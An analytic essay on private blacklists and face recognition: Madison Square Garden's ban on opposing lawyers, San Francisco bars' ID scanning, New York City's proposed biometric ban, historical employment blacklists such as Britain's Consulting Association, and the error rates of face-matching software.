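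Even if shared lists do make bars safer, that supports listing the man who punched the doorperson. Dolan's lawyers had punched nobody.

### Whether customers can punish an owner

Defenders of the right to exclude expect customers to limit its abuse. The Seventh Circuit supposed that market forces might prevent "outrageous excesses" such as a ban on people with blond hair. The law professor Richard Epstein, quoted in the Overlawyered blog post *Richard Epstein on antidiscrimination laws and common carriers* (2016), goes further. He argues that businesses should have a duty to serve people only when those people have nowhere else to go. In a competitive industry, he considers the freedom to refuse a basic liberty, because a customer who is turned away can choose another seller.

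The Castro bars are a recent test. On 10 June 2026 the news site Gazetteer SF reported that Badlands, Toad Hall and The Mix were photographing patrons and scanning their IDs at the door. At least nine bars in the district were on one flag network, and patrons mostly learned of the photographs from small placards, according to Barmann's *Three Castro Bars Raise Privacy Concerns With Facial Recognition Cameras* (2026). Campaigners feared that the federal government or a hacker might obtain what amounted to a register of gay and transgender people. Fight for the Future organised a petition and a boycott by performers, and 342 artists nationwide had signed, according to Gazetteer SF's *Bay Area artists commit to avoiding venues employing surveillance technology*. On 7 August Badlands and Toad Hall paused the system. A week later The Mix switched off its live camera but kept scanning IDs, according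 to Fight for the Future (2026).

Plaintiffs in a class action filed in Illinois in 2023 accused Patronscan of scanning facial geometry. Patronscan denies using face recognition. It says that its kiosk takes a photograph for door staff to compare with the ID, and that it has never enabled its facial comparison feature for North American customers. It also says that in California it deletes the data of patrons without flags after 21 days. If the denial is accurate, the bars were able to run a shared blacklist without biometrics because patrons had to show ID to buy a drink.

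Customers and performers thus changed the bars' conduct in about eight weeks, without a court or a new law, but their victory was partial. Aranda told Gazetteer SF, for *Members of the LGBTQ+ community have legitimate reasons to be sensitive*, that no single moment of pressure had decided the matter. Badlands kept the scanners at its Sacramento and Portland locations. It had first installed them in Sacramento because an entertainment permit required it. The campaigners also listed 1015 Folsom, a San Francisco nightclub with plenty of competitors, among the venues still using such technology, so competition does not guarantee that a venue will give it up.

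The Badlands protest also succeeded on an issue that gave every customer a reason to object, since everyone who entered had to hand over data. A list of opponents affects only the people on it. When the Garden turns away a lawyer, a Knicks fan who is not a lawyer loses nothing and may get the seat. Customers are therefore probably quicker to punish an owner for scanning them than for excluding someone else.

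The Garden's customers also have fewer places to go. A drinker who dislikes Badlands can walk to another bar, but the Knicks play their home games in one building, and Dolan controls both the team and the building. Years of bad publicity have not ended the lawyer ban. Oracle Park, San Francisco's baseball stadium, is a weak comparison. Privacy groups objected to its face scanners in 2024, and Major League Baseball now lists them at all the main gates, but fans opt in to speed up ticket checks and the scheme is not a blacklist.

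Epstein's own premise therefore leaves room for a duty to admit, depending on how widely one defines the market. Manhattan has many places to spend an evening, but only one seller of Knicks home games. New York's judges have taken a lack of alternatives into account before. In *Jacobson v. New York Racing Ass'n* (1973), the association owned three of the state's four thoroughbred tracks with betting and had refused stable space to Howard Jacobson, a licensed owner and trainer. The Court of Appeals held that an organisation with "virtual monopoly power" could not exclude a man from his trade with impunity. It let Jacobson sue for damages, though he would bear the heavy burden of proving that the refusal was not a reasonable business judgment. The court left the *Madden* rule in place for spectators such as Hutcher, the lawyer who lost his Knicks season tickets.

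## The case for restricting face scans and the case for restricting retaliation

Many people think Madison Square Garden wronged Kelly Conlon, the lawyer whom guards turned away from the Christmas show, but for different reasons. Privacy campaigners object to the cameras that identified her, while the state bar association objects above all that the company punished her for her firm's lawsuit. Speeches about the Garden tend to combine the two complaints because the company did both things to her, but they call for different laws. The Garden could still have excluded her by other means if only face scans had been banned, and it could still have scanned the whole Girl Scout troop if only retaliation had been.

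### The case against the scan

Unlike a guard watching for one man, a camera system has to measure everybody, because it cannot tell whether a face is on the list until it has turned the face into a template. If a shop has 2,000 customers a day and one is a listed thief, the software measures 1,999 other people to find him. Civil liberties groups warn that such systems can quietly build databases of people who have done nothing wrong, according to Biometric Update's report on a March 2026 City Council hearing, *New York City lawmakers push sweeping restrictions on private sector biometric surveillance*. The New York Civil Liberties Union, the ACLU's state affiliate, told the Council that biometric tools amplify the tracking of "who we are, where we go, and who we meet" (citymeetings.nyc, *Daniel Schwartz, Representative of the New York Civil Liberties Union*, 2024). If the Garden stores images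 only of people it has banned or flagged, as it says, it has little data for tracking most visitors, and the objection applies mainly to people on its list and to businesses that keep more data.

Campaigners also argue that nobody can confine a face recognition system to good uses. Their best evidence is the Garden, which says it scans faces mainly for security but began using the system against lawyers after four years. But one company's conduct does not show that every shop would do the same. The grocery chain Wegmans has acknowledged using face recognition in some stores, and the complaints about it concern shoplifting and data storage.

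The third argument is that face data can leak. "You cannot cancel your face," Council Member Shahana Hanif said at the March hearing. The Garden's files were later stolen, in June 2026, which showed that a venue's data can be breached. Lane (2026) reported in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* that Hanif also fears leaked data could help federal immigration authorities find and deport people, though she acknowledged that this was theoretical.

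Campaigners also point to mistakes. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project calls the tools biased and error-prone, and its allies cite Rite Aid, whose system repeatedly misidentified Black women as shoplifters. Such errors are a good reason to restrict an inaccurate system now, but this argument gets weaker as the software improves, while the arguments about universal scanning and leaks do not depend on error rates. The bar association's working group conceded that improvement "surely will" come but thought the threat would remain.

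Supporters of a ban made a less convincing argument at a rally outside the Garden in August. They said that the surveillance cameras had been turned off for Taylor Swift's wedding, and Michelle Dahl of the Oversight Project concluded that the technology was "not actually that necessary for security", according to ABC7 New York's *Rally held outside Madison Square Garden over use of face recognition technology* (2026). The comparison is weak because a wedding has a guest list, while a hockey game admits thousands of strangers.

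### New York City's bill

Hanif's bill, Introduction 213, would turn this case into law. It would forbid any public accommodation to use biometric recognition technology "to verify or identify a customer", according to the official summary, New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 213* (2026). The ban would cover the one-to-many search at the Garden's doors. Because it also covers verification, which is a one-to-one check, it would apparently extend to schemes that customers choose to join, such as face scans that speed up entry to a stadium. The Partnership for New York City, a business group, objects to this in *New York City Council Committee on Technology Int. 213-2025* (2026).

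According to Lane, the ban would cover face, iris, voice, fingerprint and gait scans, and businesses could not sell or share the data. Avery (2026) writes in *The Real Estate Board of New York to The City Council* that businesses would need written consent to collect the data and a public policy on when they destroy it, at the latest two years after the customer's last visit. The city's present law requires only a sign at the entrance, which supporters of the bill say most customers do not notice or do not understand.

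Customers could sue, with damages of up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless breach. The bill's 2024 predecessor, New York City Council's *Int. No. 217*, had the same title and shows how such a right could work:

- A negligent breach of the ban on identifying customers or selling their data would cost $500.
- The winner could recover lawyers' fees, and a court could order the business to stop.
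- A business that failed to post a sign or get consent would have 30 days to put it right before anyone could sue, but a business that identified customers or sold their data would have no such grace.

The right to sue matters more than the size of the damages. In the earlier theatre example, the expected penalty for listing the reviewer had to reach $169 to change the manager's mind. With damages of $5,000, a 3.4% chance of having to pay would be enough. The reviewer would not have to find out that he was listed, because the theatre would have broken the law by scanning anyone. If courts counted each scan as a separate reckless breach, an arena with 15,000 visitors would risk $75 million in damages a night. But courts might take a narrower view of who is "aggrieved", the 2024 text's word for people who may sue.

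This penalty applies to any use of face-scanning cameras, so it deters a theatre from scanning for the man who struck an usher as much as for the reviewer. It also protects only customers, whom the 2024 text defined as people who buy or lease, or might do so. The three activists in the Garden's file were not there as customers, and neither were the protesters whom a former security officer says he had orders to watch.

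Business groups want a narrower law. Avery argues that shops cannot get written consent from people before they walk in. Face recognition might also identify someone under a court order to stay away from a person who works in the building, the most sympathetic use that any opponent of the bill has named. The Partnership asks for a security exemption modelled on Washington state's law. As worded, that exemption would probably cover the Garden's system, which the Garden calls a security measure. An exemption limited to people under a court order would be safer, because a judge, not the business, would decide who belonged on the list.

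The bill has more support than ever. Its first two versions, from 2023 and 2024, lapsed when the Council's sessions ended. The present one had 26 supporters among the 51 members on 3 August 2026 (Guerrero (2026), in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*). By 14 August, after the Council's Progressive Caucus endorsed it, it had 28 co-sponsors. Samuel Levine, the city's consumer protection commissioner, told the March hearing that his agency had "no position" and no expertise in the technology (Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Deputy Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). But in August he told the rally that it was time to "ban the scan". On 5 November Owen (2026), in a press release for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, welcomed an endorsement from Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who had sponsored a similar state bill in 2025 as a member of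 the Assembly.

The bill still needs the backing of the Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, who had not endorsed it as of August. Hanif said they were in conversation, and Menin's office said only that the bill was going through the legislative process. On 12 November the Council passed Menin's own ban on surveillance pricing, the use of customers' data to set what they pay (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). The next day S.T.O.P. was still asking the Council to ban face recognition too. The bill has more time than its earlier versions, which had two-year sessions, because the present session runs until the end of 2029.

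### The case against retaliation

Opponents of retaliation agree with Dolan that the issue is the policy on lawyers, not the cameras. They think the policy was wrong because it punished people for suing. The same reasoning applies to retaliation against critics and union organisers, however they are identified.

The ban may also deter lawyers from taking cases against the company. Attorney General Letitia James's 2023 letter listed sexual harassment and job discrimination claims among those at risk. The bar association's working group asked what would happen if an airline, a hospital system or a national chain of shops treated opposing lawyers the same way. In some places the lawyer's family would lose the only nearby food store. Airlines and hospitals already know their customers' names, so a ban on face scans would do little to stop them from excluding lawyers.

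The working group's final report, presented to the association's House of Delegates in November 2023, is the most developed version of this position. NYSBA recommended two changes to New York's Civil Rights Law. One was to extend section 40-b to professional and college sports venues. The section forbids theatres, concert halls and similar places to refuse anyone over 21 who presents a ticket, unless the person is abusive or offensive or may cause a breach of the peace. Because it does not cover sport, a banned lawyer has a right to enter the Garden for a concert but not for a Knicks game. The working group reasoned that a live game takes place in only one building, drawing on a 1942 decision that had left cinemas out of the section because a film was showing at hundreds of cinemas, while a play was on at only a few theatres.

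The working group also proposed stronger remedies. A court can currently award only $100 to $500 for each violation and cannot order the venue to change its conduct. Under the proposal, it could award $1,000 to $5,000 and issue injunctions. The injunction is the more serious threat to a company that has already decided to ban lawyers from 90 firms. If the company turned away 100 of those lawyers in a year, the present maximum would cost it $50,000, which an angry owner might willingly pay, whereas an injunction would end the policy.

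Neither change mentions retaliation. Section 40-b imposes a duty to admit, so a lawyer who relies on it does not have to prove the venue's motive, which is difficult. But the rule is too wide, because its exception for abusive conduct refers to conduct "thereat or therein". A man who punched an usher last month but behaves well tonight could argue that the exception does not cover him. The rule is also too narrow, because it protects only people who already hold a ticket. The Garden's 2022 memo also reserved a right to refuse to sell tickets to opposing lawyers, and the section does not help a lawyer refused in this way. It does not help job applicants or tenants either.

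The working group suggested another method that needs no new statute. It argued that lawyers who write such policies for their clients appear to break professional rules, including one against tactics that serve mainly to "embarrass or harm a third person". It compared the ban to intimidating a witness. Since the Garden's legal department decides which firms to exclude, the lawyers making those decisions would face the threat of discipline. The Garden would answer that the policy is meant to stop improper contact with its staff. Its restaurant cases showed that this justification is weak, but it might be enough to defeat a charge under this rule.

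The working group also backed a state Biometric Privacy Act, which would require notice and written consent before a business collected a face scan. This brought it closer to the campaigners' position, but it claimed too much when it wrote that consent would prevent abuses like the Garden's. As the working group describes the act, the Garden could still make consent a condition of every ticket. No banned lawyer would agree to appear on the watchlist, but the act excludes photographs and information taken from photographs, so the Garden could argue that it needed no consent to make a template from a portrait on a law firm's website.

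The proposals seem to have made no progress in the Legislature. The Garden was still banning lawyers in 2026, and the campaign has moved from asking for consent rules to asking for bans. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, the website of a coalition of 27 organisations, lists four active state bills. Each would ban face recognition outright in a different setting, and none deals with retaliation.

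### Three cases

The table applies each kind of rule to three cases. Its middle column assumes that the Legislature had extended section 40-b to sport.

| Case | Ban on identifying customers by their bodies | Duty to admit ticket holders | Ban on punishing people for suing, speaking or organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper list of banned lawyers | Allows it | Forbids using it at the door | Forbids it |
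| A shop's face scan that finds only convicted thieves | Forbids it | Does not apply to shops | Allows it |
| A ban on lawyers that works through the names on tickets | Allows it | Forbids refusal at the door but not refusal to sell | Forbids it |

Campaigners against scanning can fairly argue that a paper blacklist hardly matters at an arena, because no guard could check every visitor against 1,500 portraits. But it matters a good deal at a small theatre whose usher knows all ten of the city's critics by sight.

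The city's current law exempts photographs that are not analysed by software, as long as the business shares them with no one except the police. The 2024 version of Hanif's bill deleted that exemption. Avery complains that the 2026 bill would prevent businesses from using photographs and unique identification numbers. Judged by the 2024 wording, he is wrong about the numbers, because the definition covers only physical characteristics. He may be right about photographs, in which case a theatre might need a violent man's written consent to keep his picture at the box office. The Council could fix this by restoring the exemption.

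The campaigners' case is hardest to make against a shop that scans only for convicted thieves. Nobody is on its list for suing or complaining, and the supermarket chain Fairway says that repeat shoplifting raises grocery costs for all customers. The campaigners would still forbid the scan, for the sake of the 1,999 other people and because they doubt that the list would stay limited to convicted thieves. They have some reason for doubt, since the bar association's working group found that many stores already use the technology on people who have not been convicted. A law against retaliation would not help a customer whom the shop wrongly suspects, or a thief who has served his sentence and has only one food shop within reach.

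If the Council banned the scans, the Garden could still enforce its blacklist by selling only named tickets and checking everyone's identity document at the door, as the Castro bars did. Suppose this took five extra seconds a person. For 15,000 visitors over 90 minutes, the arena would need about 14 more gates, on top of the 30 in the earlier example. The company would have to pay for them at every event, and the checks would annoy every fan, including those who do not care whether lawyers are excluded. That might be enough to end the practice at an arena, but a ban on scans would achieve little against a business that already checks documents.

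### What the three positions dispute

Defenders of the owner's right and campaigners against scanning disagree first about whether easier identification changes what private actors do. Dolan thinks it only does the doorman's job better. The campaigners think it creates lists that nobody would otherwise keep. Critics of retaliation can accept either answer, since they would forbid the punishment however easy identification was. The Garden's history supports both sides. It had the cameras for four years before it banned the lawyers, so the technology alone did not cause the ban. Yet a company that could not recognise its opponents' lawyers would have had much less reason to write the policy. Better evidence would come from how far blacklists reached when people kept them by hand, and from how much easier it has become to find someone.

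The two sides also disagree about which rule could be enforced. Enforcing a ban on scanning means showing that the software was running, which a visitor cannot tell by looking at a camera. The city's technology office told the March hearing that it has no complete inventory of the biometric data that city agencies collect, which suggests it would struggle to track thousands of shops. A ban on retaliation would be even harder to enforce because it requires proof of motive. The Garden sent the law firms a memo giving its reasons, but owners who faced a penalty for retaliation would learn to write "security" instead. However, people who are turned away know it and have a strong reason to sue, while people who are only scanned may never find out.

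The last dispute is about how far lists are protected speech. The Garden's file on three activists contained their public remarks and follower counts, much as a reporter's notes might, and a law against compiling it would be hard to reconcile with a free press. Hanif's bill and the bar association's proposals mostly avoid this problem, because the bill regulates face scans and the proposals regulate whom a venue can turn away. A law against lists themselves could not avoid it, and a loosely worded one might also cover Fight for the Future, which publishes the names of venues that use face scans and asks performers to refuse to play there. A more difficult case, which Stanley foresaw in 2018, is a vendor that sells employers a database of labour organisers. The vendor could say that it only publishes true information, but its customers would be buying the database to refuse people work.

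## What earlier blacklists cost, how far they reached and how they ended

Employers were checking hundreds of names a week against blacklists long before face recognition existed. This was possible because job applicants give their names, and a clerk with an alphabetical index can find one name among thousands in seconds. Portraits have no such order, so a guard at Madison Square Garden could not have used a folder of them. Employers found it harder to learn whom to list and to recognise people who had changed their names.

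Three earlier blacklists give some idea of how much those difficulties limited the practice: American employers' lists of union members, the entertainment blacklist of the 1940s and 1950s, and a card index that British building firms used until 2009. The British list is the best documented because a regulator seized it.

### Union members and labour spies

From the late nineteenth century, American employers shared the names of strikers and union members and refused to hire them. Sharing a name cost no more than sending a letter. Finding out who had joined a union was harder, because workers who expected to be fired for it kept quiet, so employers paid private detective agencies such as Pinkerton to investigate. Agency operatives took jobs in the plant, joined the union, sometimes won office in it, and sent back reports.

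A US Senate subcommittee under Robert La Follette Jr. investigated this trade from 1936. It found that General Motors alone had paid detective agencies nearly $1 million between January 1934 and July 1936. The company spent less than that on finding names, because the money also bought other services, such as advance warning of strikes. Nobody knows how many workers the employers' lists covered. Each company or trade association kept its own, and some companies and agencies destroyed papers before the subcommittee could read them. Workers could not correct an entry they had never seen, and the spies had a reason to exaggerate, because an agency that found no agitators might lose its client.

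Pinkerton gave up labour spying in 1937, after the hearings had embarrassed it. That year the Supreme Court also upheld the Wagner Act, the 1935 statute that protects workers who organise. The hearings and the ruling came too close together for anyone to say which mattered more. The growth of unions also made spies less useful, since an employer that recognised a union usually knew who its leaders were.

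### Hollywood and broadcasting

The compilers of the entertainment blacklist needed fewer spies because they could work largely from public material. In November 1947, after ten film-makers had refused to tell a congressional committee whether they were Communists, the heads of the main studios announced that they would not employ the ten or knowingly hire any Communist. In June 1950 the publishers of *Counterattack*, a newsletter founded by former FBI agents, brought out *Red Channels*, a booklet that named 151 people in broadcasting and entertainment and listed the causes and organisations each had allegedly supported. Much of this had already appeared in newspapers and government reports. The booklet compiled it in one place, and compilation also concerned the Supreme Court decades later in the case about FBI rap sheets.

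Broadcasters and advertising agencies also paid consultants to check performers before hiring them. Vincent Hartnett, who had worked on *Red Channels*, charged a few dollars a name. The blacklisters could also sell "clearance", which performers who failed a check could sometimes get by renouncing their past views or informing on others.

Checking names produced mistakes. People confused the actress Nancy Davis, later Nancy Reagan, with another Nancy Davis who had been linked to Communist causes. She took the problem to Ronald Reagan, then president of the Screen Actors Guild, but few people in her position had that kind of help.

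How well the list worked depended on whether employers could recognise the people on it. Dalton Trumbo, one of the ten film-makers, went on selling screenplays under other names and won an Academy Award as "Robert Rich" for *The Brave One* (1956). Other writers also kept working this way, though usually for much less money. Actors could not, because their work required them to show their faces.

The studios and networks enforced the list mostly because they feared losing customers. Laurence Johnson, who owned supermarkets in Syracuse, New York, threatened to put hostile signs beside the products of companies that sponsored listed performers. Sponsors could replace an actor more easily than they could recover lost sales, so Johnson could influence casting across the country.

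In 1955 the radio host John Henry Faulk helped opponents of AWARE win control of the New York branch of the broadcasters' union. AWARE, which Hartnett had helped to found, promoted blacklisting. AWARE then issued a bulletin linking Faulk to Communist causes, and he lost his sponsors and later his job at CBS. He sued AWARE, Hartnett and Johnson for libel. In 1962 a jury awarded him $3.5 million, which an appeal court cut to $550,000, and he collected only part of that.

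The verdict made selling accusations much riskier, but the film blacklist was already breaking down. In 1960 Trumbo had received screen credit under his own name for *Exodus* and *Spartacus*, because their producers had decided that audiences would tolerate it. Faulk could sue because AWARE had printed its accusations, but an actor whom a producer quietly passed over had no comparable evidence to show a jury.

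### The Consulting Association

British construction companies kept a secret blacklist, and the House of Commons Scottish Affairs Committee traced its origins in *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013). After a national building strike in the early 1970s, a group of companies began pooling information on workers they considered disruptive. They did this inside the Economic League, a body founded in 1919 to fight what its members saw as subversion. The League closed in 1993, after the press and a parliamentary inquiry had exposed its own files on individuals.

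The builders' list survived the closure. Seventeen companies or divisions of companies set up a new body, the Consulting Association, and hired a League employee, Ian Kerr, to run it. The contractor Sir Robert McAlpine lent it £10,000 to start up and another £10,000 to buy the League's cards on construction workers. The association had about 20 paying members at a time, according to Kerr's written evidence to the committee, which the trade magazine Building published in full. Over its sixteen years, 43 companies or divisions belonged to it. When the regulator seized the index, it contained 3,213 names.

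A company that was hiring faxed its list of applicants to Kerr's office, where staff looked them up. If none of them had a card, Kerr telephoned the personnel department and said "all clear". If one did, he told the department only that there was an exception. He then read the card to one senior manager and recorded whether the manager decided to refuse the applicant, hire him and watch him, or simply hire him.

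Kerr insisted that this was not a blacklist, because the companies hired about half of the people whose names matched a card. The Scottish Affairs Committee called that "evasive wordplay". The committee was right, since the companies refused the other half and none of the applicants knew about the checks.

### What each exclusion cost

Companies paid the Association an annual subscription on top of the reported price of £2.20 a name. According to the committee, each check was priced between £1.00 and £2.20 over the Association's life, and the subscription began at £3,500. The Register's *Builder blacklist boss hit with £5,000 fine* (2009) puts the subscription at £3,000. Companies paid a total of £478,937 between April 2006 and February 2009, according to Building's *Information Commissioner to serve Enforcement Notices*, or about £164,000 a year.

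Kerr said members sent him 38,000 to 40,000 names in an average year, and about 100 of them matched a card. The table divides the yearly payments by his figures.

| | Number a year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Names checked | 39,000 | £4.20 |
| Names that matched a card | 100 | £1,640 |
| Applicants refused | 50 | £3,280 |

Each refusal cost the industry more than a thousand times the advertised price of a check. The industry's payments also covered press cuttings and eight meetings a year, so the true cost per refusal may be somewhat lower.

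The count of names checked is plausible. Skanska, one of the heaviest users, estimated from its invoices that it had made about 66,000 checks. It and its predecessor companies had spent over £200,000, or roughly £3 a check including the subscription. Kerr is the only source for the number of matches, and he had a reason to understate it. The lists of submitted names no longer exist, because the companies' procedure was to destroy them at the end of each day, and Kerr burned most of his own papers. If he understated the matches by half, each refusal cost about £1,640.

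Either sum was small for a large contractor. The committee noted that disputes over pay or safety could delay a project and trigger penalty clauses. If a stoppage on a major site cost £100,000 a day (a hypothetical figure), preventing two days of stoppages a year anywhere in the industry would have paid for the whole scheme.

Recognising applicants took little work because most of them gave their real names. At a minute for each lookup, checking 39,000 names over a year would take one clerk less than three hours a working day. Some workers tried to avoid recognition. Ian Davidson, the MP who chaired the committee, read part of the index and published extracts in an annex to its report, *Blacklisting in Employment*. One entry is about a worker who had changed his name to get work, and another is about a man who had changed his date of birth and his National Insurance number, the personal number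 used for tax and benefits. Both were found out, but anyone who evaded the index would have left no trace in it, so the cards cannot show how often a false name worked.

### Who was on the cards

The companies described the people on the cards as troublemakers. Balfour Beatty, another member, told the committee that it had wanted to prevent unlawful acts on its sites. A few entries fit that description, such as one about a man said to have taken part in a violent picket. Many more are about ordinary union work. Davidson found entries on men who had become elected safety representatives, raised hazards with a site manager, or taken an employer to a tribunal. Others recorded that someone had sold a socialist newspaper or organised a petition about homelessness. Davidson read only about a fifth of the material and chose what to print, so the extracts are not representative, but they show that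 the index listed opponents as well as people a company might reasonably fear.

Contributors were careless about evidence. One wrote that there was "no proof of anything" against a man but that he travelled with a gang whose leader was known. Others wondered whether two men were twins, or whether a set of details belonged to somebody's son. One entry was about the marriages of a worker's girlfriend.

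Nobody could appeal, and good work was only a partial defence. In 2005 a company turned down a man who had worked for it for six years through subcontractors. The project manager, a friend of his, asked why and was told that the man had failed the company's security checks. The manager vouched for him as one of the best workers on the site, and the company agreed to "note and monitor" him. The manager could step in only because he had learned that there had been a check.

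Without such a friend, people drew the wrong conclusions. GMB (2016), the general trade union that represented some of the workers, published extracts from their High Court statements. One man's wife thought he was not trying hard enough to find a job. Their daughter cried at school because she believed nobody wanted to work with her father.

### The raid and the £5,000 fine

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had known about the Economic League for years but had no power over it. The Data Protection Act 1984 covered only electronic records, and the League deliberately kept its files on paper, the ICO's deputy commissioner David Smith told MPs (Scottish Affairs Committee, *Minutes of Evidence*, 2012). The Data Protection Act 1998 extended the law to paper records with an organised structure, which included Kerr's index. Smith conceded that a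 list on unsorted scraps of paper might still escape the law, but nobody could check 39,000 names a year without organised records.

The regulator still needed to find the list. In June 2008 *The Guardian* published an article based partly on the account of someone who had taken part in the blacklisting. Investigators used telephone records to trace Kerr to an office in Droitwich, in the English Midlands, and searched the office in February 2009. The Association stopped trading at once.

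The penalties were slight. Smith explained that the Act did not forbid blacklisting as such. Shops could lawfully share databases of staff dismissed for theft if they told employees and let them challenge their entries. The Association broke the Act by operating in secret, but the regulator could not then punish such a breach. It could only order the companies to stop, and it ordered 14 of them to do so. A company that had telephoned Kerr for a yes or no and written nothing down might not have broken the Act.

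Kerr was prosecuted for failing to register with the regulator. The magistrates thought the £5,000 maximum they could impose was "wholly inadequate" and declined to sentence him, but the Crown Court then fined him £5,000, with £1,187 in costs, according to Building's *Private detective who traded details of 3,213 workers for profit*. The fine equalled about eleven days of the Association's income, and Sir Robert McAlpine paid it for him.

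The regulator was slow to tell the people on the cards. It first invited anyone who suspected they were listed to ask. About 2,400 people telephoned and 620 wrote in, and it matched 198 of them to a card, 6% of the list. Most people who asked could not be matched, and most people on the list had not asked, which is strong evidence that workers cannot infer a blacklisting from rejections alone. The regulator said that many of the addresses were too old to use. It later began contacting people itself, with help from trade unions, the credit agency Equifax and the government's pensions department, according to an ICO factsheet.

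The investigators took between 5% and 10% of the papers in the office because their warrant covered only the construction blacklist. Kerr said the rest was mostly administrative and public material, but he confirmed that he had held files on environmental activists. He destroyed those files, and only the activists' names survive.

### The lawsuits

Dave Smith, an engineer (no relation of the deputy commissioner), failed in his first attempt to sue. He took the contractor Carillion to an employment tribunal, where it accepted that he had been blacklisted. He lost because he had worked for Carillion through a subcontractor, so it was not legally his employer.

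Unions and law firms then brought claims in the High Court that did not depend on an employment contract. The grounds included conspiracy, misuse of private information, defamation and breach of the Data Protection Act, according to *Blacklisted workers win compensation and apology from construction companies* (2016), a statement by Leigh Day, the firm that acted for GMB's members. Eight large contractors made limited admissions in October 2015 and settled in the week before an eleven-week trial was due to start. In May 2016 they apologised in open court for the loss of employment and distress they had caused.

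The 116 GMB members received £5.4 million between them, in sums of £10,000 to £200,000. GMB estimated the total for all 771 claimants at about £75 million, including some £25 million in legal costs. Excluding those costs, the average was about £65,000 each, which Morby also calculated in *Eight contractors to payout £75m over blacklisting*. Other workers accepted smaller sums from the companies' own compensation scheme, and the total paid through it is unknown.

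These sums were far larger than what the companies had paid for the list. If the Association's income had been steady at £164,000 a year, its members would have spent about £2.6 million over sixteen years, against a final bill of £75 million. But a director who in 1993 put the chance of such a bill at 1% would have calculated an expected penalty of only £750,000, or £47,000 a year, for the whole industry. The expected penalty would have equalled the cost of running the scheme only if the chance were about 3.5%. A much lower estimate would have been reasonable for most of the Association's life, because the index was hidden and the old law covered only computer records.

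The claims also depended on the raid, because the cards were the workers' main evidence and Kerr could otherwise have burned them all. GMB complained that the regulator was still disclosing relevant records a week before the trial was due to begin.

### What kept the lists short

Companies checked tens of thousands of applicants a year against the British list, so the cost of checking did not limit it. Yet the list covered only about 3,200 people, even after a whole industry had spent more than thirty years adding to it.

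A better explanation is the effort it took to find people to list. Kerr read radical newspapers and magazines, and in his League days he had attended political meetings above pubs, according to Hurst's *Blacklist chief officer serves up bombshells in front of room*. But most entries came from managers who had noticed somebody on their own sites, and some came from electricians' union officials reporting on members. A worker whom none of them had noticed stayed off the list. This limit disappeared once, after disputes during the extension of London's Jubilee Line in the late 1990s, when an attachment was added to the cards with at least 500 names and National Insurance numbers of people believed to have worked there. If those names are among the 3,213, that one project supplied about a sixth of the list. Several of the cards say, in nearly the same words, that the man had let himself be "drawn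 along" by events.

The companies also had reasons not to refuse everyone on the list. Kerr said that a manager would consider how scarce skilled workers were in the trade, how old the information was and how soon the contract would finish. A contractor that needed electricians in a hurry would hire a union activist and watch him. Employers built the index and supplied it with names because they all wanted to avoid strikes, but each also wanted to finish its own jobs, which is why half the people who matched a card still got work. In Hollywood, too, the blacklist weakened once individual producers saw more profit in crediting a listed writer than in avoiding him.

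Secrecy seems to have affected how long a list lasted more than how many people were on it. *Red Channels* was on public sale and still ended careers, because sponsors feared their customers' reaction more than a lawsuit. The builders' index ran for more than three decades, including its years inside the League, and few people even inside the companies knew what it was. At Skanska the finance department paid the invoices on one director's signature, though the Scottish Affairs Committee found it implausible that nobody else knew anything about it.

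Because the blacklists were secret, exposure was also effective against them, but only when an authority could act on it. Bad publicity closed the Economic League in 1993, but the builders moved their cards to a new office. Publicity in 2008 led to a search warrant, and the index closed permanently. Smith told MPs in 2012 that he had no evidence of a successor, and the government had by then introduced regulations against blacklisting. The head of Balfour Beatty's British construction business told the committee that his company would have changed its practices without the raid, though more slowly, but he conceded that there was no evidence of that.

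## How cheaply faces and anonymous accounts can now be identified

The British builders' index stayed at about 3,200 names largely because somebody had to notice a worker before anyone could list him. A man who joined a protest on his day off, or used an invented name to complain about a building site on a forum, had a fair chance of staying off it. Today a face-search website may be able to identify the man at the protest for a few cents, and a language model may be able to identify the man on the forum for a few dollars. Both also identify the wrong people, and it is easy to underestimate how often.

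### From a camera to an alert

A face recognition system at a door detects a face, turns it into a template, scores the template against those on a watchlist, and alerts a guard if any score passes the owner's threshold. Each watchlist entry consists of a template and whatever information the keeper has attached to it. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides, shows an example database in which one entry has a name and a flight number, and another records only that an unknown person appeared in London on a certain date. A theatre could therefore put a heckler on its watchlist without ever learning their name.

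The simplest systems compare each visitor with everyone on the list. Others organise the templates into an index so they can skip most comparisons, which is faster and may keep false matches from rising as the list grows. NIST warns that deleting a person from such an index may not be simple, which would matter to a fan who has persuaded an arena to lift his ban.

The threshold distinguishes a door system from the traditional police search. Police systems have usually returned a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores, for a detective to review. If the suspect is not in the database, every face returned is wrong. A venue cannot have someone review candidates for each of 20,000 visitors, so it relies on the threshold to prevent alerts for nearly all of them.

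### How often the software is wrong

NIST tests the algorithms that companies submit and measures two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of searches for listed people that fail to return the right entry. The false-alert rate is the share of searches for unlisted people that return anyone.

The best products rarely miss anyone in good photographs. According to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), algorithms from four leading companies missed between 0.10% and 0.15% of people at a false-alert rate of 0.1%. At 0.15%, the software would miss about two of the 1,500 lawyers reportedly banned from Madison Square Garden if they all came. Accuracy was already similar in early 2023, when Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that the French company Idemia had matched 99.88% of faces in a test with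 12 million mugshots. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in the 12-million test and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it did not publish the error rates.

Critics object that NIST's photographs are cleaner than those from real cameras. NIST accepts that poor photographs cause more misses, but points out that false matches occur even with good ones. An arena's cameras record people in caps looking at their phones, so its miss rate is probably well above 0.15%. ID Tech reports that SenseTime, one of the four leading companies, missed 5% of people when their heads were turned significantly.

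The false-alert rate depends on the length of the list. Let m be the chance that the software mistakes one stranger for another in a single comparison, and N the number of people listed. The software has to reject an unlisted visitor N times in a row to stay silent, so

false-alert rate = 1 − (1 − m)^N ≈ N × m

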